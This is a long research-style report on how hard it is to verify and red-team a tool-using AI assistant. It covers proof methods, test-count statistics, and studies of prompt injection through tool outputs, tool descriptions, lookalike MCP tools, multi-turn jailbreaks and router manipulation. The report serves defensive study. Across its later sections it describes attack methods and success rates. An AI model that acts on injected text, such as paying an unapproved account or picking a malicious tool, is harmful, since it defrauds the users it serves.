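Assuming that attackers keep everything they gain can add false attacks but can't hide real ones, as long as the analyst also lists conditions such as "the alarm is off" as things an attacker can gain. If the analysis finds no attack, there is none in the full model either. But it ignores the protection provided by permissions that expire and tools that switch off at the right moment. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* criticises monotonic methods because they can't represent some real situations, and proposes a rule-based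 method that can represent more of them and still scales better than model checkers. For the office assistant, a simple fix is to track "outside text is present while the payment tool is on" as a single fact. Each such addition makes the model more accurate and slightly larger.

The loss of a right or approval also matters when the condition to be proved refers to it. Harrison and colleagues assumed in one proof that they could ignore deleted rights. Tripunitara and Li showed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this was a mistake, although the theorem holds with a corrected proof. Under the original definition, a right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that lacked it just before. Deleting Joe's right to read a file and then restoring it therefore counts as a leak, even though Joe has no more rights than he started with. Tripunitara and Li consider it more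 natural to compare with the starting state. For an assistant, though, the condition might be that it never pays a supplier after the user has withdrawn approval, and an analysis in which approvals never disappear cannot check that.

### Proofs that AI writes

Until recently, the expert labour required was an obstacle even for software whose structure suited verification. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

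AI has changed this considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

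The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed many varied inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. For 239 of them, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Proofs can cover them all because programs process their input repetitively. If an engineer shows that a loop stays within its allotted memory on each pass whenever it has done so up to that point, the argument covers an input of any length.

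Users of these proofs don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model can safely produce nonsense because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again. In this project, the checker was the core of Rocq, an established proof system.

The proofs total about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, while Keles (2026) speaks of a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. OpenNET also gives a typical figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A typical figure can't show whether that ratio stays the same for larger programs, but if it did, the length of the proofs would grow linearly with the code,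 even though the number of states can grow exponentially.

The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the older project proved more. Its proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, whereas a program can satisfy the new proofs and still give wrong answers. According to EconoTimes, each new proof also concerns particular entry points (here, the functions that a fuzz test calls) and assumes a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover faults in real hardware.

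Some of these limits are already easing. x86 processors are much more common than RISC-V ones but harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86. Like Claude's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

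Attempts at proof also find bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example closer to the office assistant. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, asked an AI model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification, accept that the bugs were real but say that such an exercise does not show the code is correct. They think that now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

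Keles likewise warns that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified", and that such software can still have bugs. For example, in a case reported on the blog kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a compression program and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. But the program depended on Lean's runtime software, which the proof did not cover and which contained a memory error.

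### Leaving the language model out of the proof

A proof needs an exact description of each component's behaviour. For the payment function, that description is its code. For a language model, it is billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to derive from them a short statement such as "text in an email never changes which account the assistant pays". The decisive obstacle is the lack of regularity, not the number of possible emails. The library proofs also cover an astronomical number of inputs, because one argument about a loop covers inputs of every length. No known argument about a language model covers every wording of an injection.

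The condition to be proved is also hard to state. A message saying "Please use our new account" might be an injection or a genuine notice from a supplier who has changed banks. A formal specification would need a rule that separates the two for every possible message, and writing such a rule would mean solving much of the original problem.

Engineers can avoid both difficulties by treating the language model as an unknown component that may request any tool call at any time. This assumption is more pessimistic than the three-fact model, in which the assistant misbehaved only after reading the fraudster's text. If the payment function still rejects every unapproved account, the result holds for every injection and every language model, including new versions of the current one. Proofs therefore fit best with agent designs that enforce their rules in ordinary software while the agent runs.

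Assuming the worst about the assistant's behavior limits what an engineer can prove. An unrestricted assistant can mark the email about the contract deadline as read, so a model checker finds a violation after one step. The developer can remove that ability or make the assistant ask the user every time, but either change makes the assistant less useful. Such a proof also can't show that the assistant will pay an approved supplier the right amount unless the software has a trustworthy record of what the user owes.

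Even the proof about unapproved accounts depends on what happens outside the software. If a fraudster phones the user and persuades them to approve the new account, the assistant will send the money there without violating anything the engineer has proved.

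## How many tests a given level of confidence needs

Nobody can yet prove how the language model inside the office assistant will behave, so testers have to run the assistant many times and draw conclusions from the results. A few thousand runs can be enough to estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, although they cover a negligible share of the states and chains that even a small agent has.

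### Clean runs

If a tester runs N tasks picked at random from those that users give the assistant and sees no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. An assistant that fails such tasks with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of completing all N without a failure. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 runs with no failures, the upper bound is about one failure in 1,000 runs. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the bound would be about 1.6 in 1,000.

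The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of possible states. Going from ten to twenty yes-or-no state variables multiplies the configurations an exhaustive check must cover by about a thousand, but the tester still needs only 3,000 clean runs for the same bound. For the same reason, opinion pollsters interview about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

The number of runs depends instead on how low the failure rate has to be. If 10,000 users each give the assistant 100 tasks a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a year. To bound the expected number at one a year, the developer needs three million runs without a failure. The testing needed therefore grows in proportion to how much people use the assistant, and also depends on how much loss the developer can accept.

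The bound applies to the average over all tasks, which can hide a rare but dangerous combination. If only one task in 10,000 involves both a calendar invitation and file sharing, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none. A tester who wants the same bound for each of the ten-tool assistant's 12 direct pairs of entry point and harmful action needs 3,000 runs per pair, or 36,000 in total. Doubling the tools raises the pairs to 48 and the total to 144,000, so the number of runs grows superlinearly when the bound must hold for each pair.

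### Attackers and new tools

Attackers choose their emails deliberately, not at random. Suppose one wording of the hidden text about a new bank account works 60% of the time, and no genuine supplier has ever sent it. Even three million ordinary tasks would produce no failure of this kind. The bound would be correct for ordinary use, but it would be no help once a fraudster had found the wording.

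Testers can instead draw attacks at random from a collection, but the bound then covers only attacks drawn from that collection. For most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, a bound calculated from the original tests would have been badly wrong for an adaptive attacker, however many tests it used.

A developer who adds a tool also can't rely on old test results. Users start giving the assistant new kinds of task, so the old sample no longer represents real use. Results for the old tasks may be out of date too, because the model usually reads the descriptions of all its tools, and a new description can change what it does even on tasks that don't use the new tool. In ordinary software, a developer can often show that a change cannot affect certain functions and keep the test results for those functions. Nobody can show this for a language model, so it is safer to repeat all N runs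 for each new version. Ten versions then take 10N runs, which is linear growth but still a lot of testing for a developer who adds a tool every week.

### Covering every pair of settings

Testers can also choose tests that are certain to include particular combinations of conditions. In combinatorial testing, they list the factors that might matter, such as whether the assistant is logged in to the bank and whether the spending limit is high. They then build a covering array, which is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors (or any three, or more) appears at least once.

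Ten on/off factors have 1,024 configurations, but six tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two factors. In one test, all ten factors are off. Each factor is on in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each factor, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five. Any two of these sets overlap, so some test has both factors on. Because the sets differ, some test has only the first factor on and another has only the second. The all-off test covers the remaining combination.

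Eight tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two of twenty factors. One test has every factor off, and each factor is on in a different set of four of the other seven tests. There are 35 such sets, so eight tests can handle up to 35 factors. As factors are added, the number of configurations grows exponentially, but the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically.

The number of tests needed rises much faster with the number of factors that interact. Covering every combination of values for t factors, each with v possible values, takes at least v^t tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a device with 20 inputs that each have ten possible values. The device has 10^20 configurations, and covering every combination of values for any four inputs takes roughly 20,000 tests. Covering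 every combination for any six would take at least a million.

The method therefore works well if failures depend on only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw depended on four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure involved more than six. The US standards agency NIST reports on its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that, in several studies, covering all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. NIST adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

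These records may understate how complex failures can be. A fault that needs ten conditions at once rarely occurs by accident, so it seldom appears in error reports, but an attacker can create all ten conditions deliberately. The medical study also had to leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the records lacked enough information.

The method works well for the parts of an agent that have only a few possible values each, such as logins, spending limits and approvals. Testers can check how the payment function handles these by sending it calls from a script, without using the language model. Wording is much harder to reduce to a short list. Testers of ordinary software handle large ranges of values by dividing them into classes and assuming that if one value in a class works, the others do too. Two injections with the same meaning could be put in the same class, but the model might follow one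 and not the other.

A language model can also respond differently to the same input, so one clean run of each test is not enough. To bound the failure rate at 1% in each of the eight tests for twenty factors, a tester needs about 300 clean runs of each, or 2,400 in total. That is still far fewer than the 1,048,576 possible combinations, but the runs cover only the wordings the tester chose. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, and an agent's trajectory is a sequence of events.

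### The cost of the next vulnerability

Testers who have found several flaws need to know how much effort further searching will take. The best measurements come from fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to make other software crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to run two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Each program in one set of 25 contained a known vulnerability, and they fuzzed each of these programs 20 times, for six hours each time.

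They then calculated how the timings would have changed with more machines, assuming that doubling the number of machines would halve the time needed for the same inputs, with no loss from coordination. Real machines would do somewhat worse.

Adding machines made it much faster to find the same bugs again. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to crash the same number of programs fell from almost six hours to under a minute. But within a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so a linear increase in vulnerabilities found required an exponential increase in machines. A linear fit of the number of vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. For some programs the returns were even worse. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of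 the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Böhme and Falk attribute this to some bugs being much rarer than others. Suppose random inputs trigger one bug in a program about once in 100 tries, another once in 1,000, another once in 10,000, and so on. A hundred inputs will probably find the easiest bug, but each further bug takes ten times as many inputs as the last. Doubling the inputs still roughly doubles the chance of finding any particular undiscovered bug, until that chance gets fairly high. The number of inputs needed grows exponentially because the remaining bugs keep getting rarer. It would not grow this way if all bugs were equally rare, or if only one were left.

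This means a red team may find the first failure easily even when it can't find the last ones. But the exponential growth in effort applies to tools that generate inputs partly at random, and security practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better method can reduce the effort needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude. A person or language model that reads the agent's replies and revises the attack is using a better method in this sense, so evidence on agents has to come from attackers of that kind. The programs also stayed the same size, so the experiments measure how effort rises with the number of bugs found, not with the number of tools or state variables.

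### Paddy and Brian

A lot of testing may not protect a defender if the attacker needs only one bug. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each found about once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, a part-time attacker, tests it for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends an army's computers, has the source code, a large staff and ten million hours of testing a year.

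Paddy finds about one bug in the first year. Brian, with 10,000 times Paddy's resources, finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he misses Paddy's bug. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's, both ten times what these assumptions imply. The correct figures make the argument stronger.

The example also shows that as a product grows, the red-teaming effort needed to find one failure can stay flat while the effort needed to find them all grows slightly faster than the product. Suppose the product doubles in size and has twice as many bugs, and each bug becomes twice as rare because testers spread the same hours over twice as much software. Paddy still finds about one bug a year. If Brian wanted to find every bug by this kind of random testing, the expected time would rise from about 14 billion hours to about 30 billion.

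Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 helpers, but that is still far less effort than Brian, the defender, needs. One change might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. Developers might also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Mediation applies this last idea to agents by letting the tester concentrate on a few checks.

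The argument depends on there being so many bugs that Paddy and Brian rarely find the same one. Rescorla accepted this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, which examined vulnerability records for four operating systems and found no significant sign that vulnerabilities were running out. He concluded that people who look for vulnerabilities to report rarely find the ones attackers would have found.

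Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, disagreed. He collected more careful data on a version of the OpenBSD operating system, and two statistical models that fitted the data implied its vulnerabilities were running out. Microsoft's patch announcements also showed that different people often found the same vulnerability within a fairly short time. Ozment did not regard either result as conclusive, and a later analysis with more data found that the decline in OpenBSD began later and was slower than he had estimated. But people would be unlikely to find the same vulnerability so often if software contained a million equally rare bugs.

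Brian's prospects improve greatly if bugs differ in rarity as much as Böhme and Falk's results suggest. Suppose 100 bugs each turn up about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours of testing, another 100 once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and so on for every further tenfold range. If Brian tests for ten million hours and fixes what he finds before Paddy starts, Paddy can expect to find only about 0.004 bugs in 1,000 hours. Ten times as much testing by Brian would reduce that number tenfold, whereas in Anderson's version it would reduce the number only from 0.99 to 0.90. Paddy would still find about four bugs if each range contained 100,000 instead of 100.

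Testers can get some idea of which situation they are in by comparing the flaws that independent red teams find. If one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. Its 15 flaws are therefore probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If they had found no flaws in common, the total would probably be much larger.

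Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes a similar method in which someone plants errors for testers to find. If testers find 70 of 100 planted errors and 70 others, about 30 unplanted errors probably remain. Anderson warns that the true number is almost always higher, because unknown errors tend to be harder to find than known ones. Two red teams that try the same well-known injections would also underestimate what remains, since their findings would overlap heavily even if many unusual attacks were still undiscovered.

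### Failure rates too low to test

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. Civil aircraft, for example, must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to show that a system meets such a requirement.

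They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run for another t₀ hours without a failure. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

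For a 95% chance of no failure, a system must first run without failure for 19 times as long as the period of use. So a developer who wants to be 95% sure that the office assistant will get through its next 10,000 tasks without a failure must first see it complete 190,000 without one.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but most of the confidence comes from that earlier reason. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in the developer's record, good engineering practice and formal proofs. Each helped somewhat, but none came close to supporting a billion hours for complex software. They also warned that reliability measured in one environment does not carry over to another, a problem an agent's developer faces after adding a tool.

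Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair tends to improve the program less. In one command-and-control system, testers had run the program for 22 times its current estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the current estimate, which had risen less than fourfold.

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether to trust the program that decides if a run has passed. This is a serious concern for agents. If an automated judge notices only half of the assistant's failures, N apparently clean runs give an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/N instead of 3/N.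 If the judge never notices when the assistant wrongly marks an email as read, no number of runs can bound the rate of that failure.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that they never set a fixed number for it.

### Forecasting from near misses

Testers normally record a pass whenever the model doesn't fail, however close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each query by estimating its "elicitation probability", the probability that the model will respond harmfully. If a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions 9,999 times out of 10,000, the elicitation probability is 0.01%. Testers can estimate it by repeating the query many times. For one specific harmful sentence, they can calculate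 it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

The risk in a large deployment often comes mainly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few simple patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed a pattern in which −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample becomes ten times larger, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query expected in the sample. In this invented example, the factor is 0.8.

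| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |

Testers could measure the top two rows with 1,000 queries and forecast the other two. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test sample and extending it.

The forecasts were tested on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated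 the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

Those tests were mostly about the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the dangerous instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

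They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, for the same reason that an attack that rarely succeeds becomes dangerous when a fraudster sends it to a thousand inboxes.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test sample. They expect the method to work beyond that, but checking would take millions or billions of queries. The forecasts depend on only ten of the test queries, so they can change noticeably if different test queries are chosen.

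A red team could use the same approach for the office assistant by measuring how likely each of 1,000 injected emails is to cause a wrong payment, then forecasting that probability for the riskiest of 100,000 similar emails. After adding a tool, the developer would have to retest the 1,000 emails but would not need to test all 100,000.

Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the queries that actually arrive, so that developers can see the risk rising before a failure occurs. This could reveal a fraudster who tries weak attacks on the live assistant and gradually improves them, but not one who practises on a private copy and sends only the attack that works.

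## Measured effects of more tools and more entry points

No published study appears to have added tools to one agent step by step, with everything else fixed, and counted the working attacks at each size. A few studies vary the number of tools in a narrow setting, and the rest vary where the attack enters or the agent's whole design. Their results show that a new tool can help an attacker, hinder them or make no difference, but they don't establish a general rule for how the number of working attacks grows as tools are added.

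### The same text in two places

A tool has two entry points: its output, such as the text of an email, and its description, which tells the model what the tool does and when to call it. The model reads the description in every run, even when it never calls the tool. If an outside company supplies the tool, that company controls both the output and the description.

This changes the number of attack paths for the office assistant, where each path pairs an entry point with a harmful action. A currency converter that the developer wrote adds no paths, but one from a stranger adds two entry points and, with three acting tools, six paths.

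Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared these two entry points. They gave 13 language models the same malicious text in either the output or the description of a tool that the attacker controlled. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the other tools stayed the same. They made 6,830 attempts, using tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack.

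| Model | ASR, text in the output | ASR, text in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Neither entry point is more dangerous in general. But in 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer on one entry point looked less safe on the other. A company that chose between two models by testing only outputs would often have chosen differently after testing descriptions.

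Testing outputs alone understated the higher of a model's two attack success rates (ASRs) by 9.1 percentage points on average, but by only 1.4 points at the median. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average, which falls to 2.1 points without them. The second entry point therefore added little risk for most models. The output tests did not reveal the two exceptions, which were the only models of the 13 with an ASR below 10% on outputs.

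The study tested two entry points with one type of malicious text, which did not adapt to the target. Sakib and colleagues also removed the text's persuasive elements one at a time on some of the more vulnerable models, and each removal raised the success rate, so the original was not the strongest text of its type. An attacker who tuned the text separately for each entry point might therefore succeed more often at both, which could widen or close the gap between them.

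### What another entry point costs to test

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that came through tool outputs. If those attacks had been a random sample, a tester could have been 95% confident that the true success rate of such attacks was below about 0.7%. But the same text succeeded more than a quarter of the time when it was placed in descriptions. A developer therefore can't assume that a clean result at an old entry point applies to a new one, and has to run new tests there.

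The number of tests a red team needs depends on its purpose, and a team that only wants to find a failure can run fewer. Sakib and colleagues simulated a tester who tries five attacks at each of the two entry points, then uses only the entry point where more of them succeeded for the remaining tests. This tester measured an average ASR of 44.1%, compared with 37.5% for a tester who always used outputs and 46.5% for one who always knew the more vulnerable entry point. The ten initial runs thus recovered about 73% of the difference between the other two testers. A single attack at each entry point recovered 42%.

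Results from other tasks helped nearly as much. When the tester chose the entry point from a model's results on three of the benchmark's task areas, the choice was right for the fourth area 77% of the time, though 13 models are too few to rule out zero gain. The method did worse than always testing outputs when the tester had to predict from models of other families. It also may not carry over to different software. In a small replication with simpler tasks, Llama-3.3-70B was more vulnerable through descriptions than through outputs (75% against 25%), although on AgentDojo it was far more vulnerable through outputs.

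Testing each entry point five times takes little effort, and that effort grows linearly with the number of entry points. But so few attempts reliably reveal only serious weaknesses. If an attack works 10% of the time, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time.

Showing that no failure remains takes much more testing. Sakib and colleagues found that a given model's resistance depended even more on the attacker's goal than on the entry point, so testing each entry point with one goal is not enough. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure for each pair of entry point and harmful action, so the total grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The ten-tool assistant needs 3,600 runs, and the stranger's currency converter adds another 1,800.

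Defences also need separate tests for each entry point. On banking tasks with three of the models, repeating the user's request to the model lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR for tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. Marking off outside text with special delimiters hardly changed either rate. A filter that removed tools before they reached the model stopped every attack through either entry point, but utility fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

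The timing of an attack matters as well as its entry point. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed malicious text in the output of one of the first five tool calls in a run. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when the text was in the first call's output, 4 of 20 for the second, 2 of 20 for the third, and none for the fourth or fifth. With samples this small, zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The paper also treats only the first three positions as part of the agent's usual sequence of calls, so some runs may have ended before the agent read the later texts. Still, the result suggests that a tool the agent normally calls first deserves more testing than one it calls last.

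### More tools to choose from

A larger set of tools can make an attack harder by changing what the model reads. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who publish a malicious tool and want agents to call it. The attacker first uses a program to adjust a short string of characters in a private copy of the agent's environment until the model reliably picks the malicious tool, and then keeps the string fixed.

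In one experiment, the string was tuned in an environment with three tools and then used on agents with more tools. The tuning was also repeated with larger sets of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success after tuning with 3 tools | Success after tuning with larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.67% | 100% |
| 5 | 66.67% | 83.33% |
| 8 | 33.33% | 66.67% |
| 20 | 0% | 66.67% |

In the left-hand results, an attack that had worked every time with three tools failed completely with 20. The right-hand results show that most of this protection came from the attacker's lack of preparation. Many tools are public, so an attacker can often guess which ones an agent has and practise on copies of them.

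Each percentage comes from only six runs with one small model (Qwen-2.5-7B) on one task, so the fall from 100% to 66.67% in the right-hand column is a difference of two runs and could be chance. The experiment also leaves out the attacker's effort, which matters most for the comparison with defence. Tuning with the original small set took two and a half to three hours on one graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues give no time for the larger sets, so the preparation for 20 tools might have taken about as long or many times longer.

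An attacker does not always need to know what other tools are available. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) set up a marketplace of five interchangeable tools, where a model initially chose a given tool about 20% of the time. An attacking model then repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description to make it more popular. With DeepSeek as the target, that tool's share rose to 81.6%, and it still reached about 73% when the attacker could see only one tool while tuning. Fixed advertising text, with no tuning, reached 68.7% on DeepSeek and beat the tuned version on all five other models. The attacker was trying to win business from competitors, which is less demanding than making an agent act against its user.

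An attacker can also add several tools. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested this with agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP lets an agent combine tools from several providers but does not require the agent to verify which provider a tool comes from. The user wanted to fetch a dataset with a legitimate tool. The attacker offered 1, 3, 5 or 10 lookalike tools, and an attack succeeded if the agent chose any of them.

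The experiment covered five models under six conditions, which differed in how closely the lookalike tools' descriptions and expected inputs matched the real tool's. Each rate comes from 50 runs. These four cases show the range of results.

| Model and lookalikes | 1 tool | 3 tools | 5 tools | 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max, matching inputs, unrelated description | 40% | 86% | 88% | 100% |
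| GPT-5.4, copied description, unrelated inputs | 0% | 12% | 26% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3, description that claims authority, unrelated inputs | 56% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, copied description, matching inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going from one lookalike to ten raised the success rate in 12 of the 30 combinations of model and condition, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in 16. Of the 16 unchanged rates, five were already at 100% with a single lookalike and ten stayed at zero.

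An agent that chose at random would pick a lookalike half the time when there was one and 91% of the time when there were ten, so we should expect some increase just because the attacker controls more of the options. The rate for Qwen3.7 Max (first row) rose roughly in line with random choice, while the rate for GPT-5.4 (second row) stayed well below it. DeepSeek V3's rate fell, and Anbiaee and colleagues do not establish why.

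When there were lookalike tools, Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use. When the lookalikes had a copied description and unrelated inputs, it never chose a lookalike, but it asked in 22% of runs with one lookalike and 100% with ten. This doesn't directly help the attacker, but a user who has to answer the question every time may eventually answer carelessly.

GPT-5.4's results in the second row come closest to a growth curve. Between three and ten lookalikes, −ln(1 − P) rises from 0.13 to 0.42, roughly in proportion to their number, which is consistent with each lookalike adding a small, independent chance of success. This is weak evidence, because the rates are based on 6 and 17 successes, a single lookalike had none, and the same model's results in other conditions follow a different pattern. The experiment also covers only one task with one legitimate tool, so it measures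 how an attacker can crowd out that tool, not what happens when a developer adds useful ones.

### When tools interrupt the attack

Some attacks rely on a long, carefully managed conversation, which tool calls can disturb. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three such attacks against a small Llama model, with and without simulated tools. The attacker was the user, who tried to jailbreak the model into 200 kinds of harmful behaviour from a standard test set.

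| Attack | ASR without tools | ASR with tools | Behaviours gained | Behaviours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51% | 56% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91% | 78% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Crescendo moves gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls and their results interrupt this progression and fill the context with other material. ActorAttack sets up characters and roles early, and tools may make its scenario more convincing. These explanations fit the averages, but no experiment tested them separately.

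For a red team, the columns of gains and losses matter more than the averages. Without tools, Crescendo failed on 18 of the 200 behaviours. With tools, it succeeded on 11 of those 18, even though its overall success rate fell by 13 points. A tester who assumed the 18 were still safe and retested only the rest would have missed all 11. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the attacking model writes different messages in each run. Even so, a lower average success rate after a developer adds tools does not show that previously safe behaviours are still safe.

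Dou and Yang compared having tools with having none, so their results do not show the effect of going from ten tools to twenty. The results also do not transfer easily to prompt injection, where the attacker often has a single email and no conversation to interrupt.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

If extra tools give attackers more to work with, a developer could hide the ones a task doesn't need. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested this in a small pilot. In one setup, the agent saw every tool. In another, it searched for tools and wrote short programs that called them. In a third, a separate model called a router read the task first and showed the agent only the tools the task seemed to need, about 2.4 on average.

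Each setup had 108 runs with malicious text in tool results. The attack success rate was 14.8% when the agent saw everything, 9.3% when it searched and wrote programs, and 0% with the router. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Zero successes in 108 runs would normally be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, but the runs covered only one agent and six tasks. Rai wrote both the attacks and one of the defences, and only one style of attack ever worked.

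According to Rai, the result was zero because the tools that the attacker wanted the agent to use were usually unavailable. In the office assistant, hiding the payment and file-sharing tools during a task that only requires a message would reduce the direct pairs from 12 to 4. But this would not stop the invoice fraud, because the user's task needs the payment tool. Hiding tools works best against attacks that need tools the user's task doesn't require.

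The router also becomes a target. Rai put one malicious tool in the catalogue, and its description bluntly demanded that the router select it. A general language model acting as router showed this tool to the agent in all 39 tasks, but never did so with two milder descriptions. A smaller model that scored each tool separately let the blunt version through in 62% of tasks. Rai therefore warns against treating the router's choice as permission to use a tool. A red team has to test the router as well as the agent, and its tests of the agent are valid only for the tools the router lets through.

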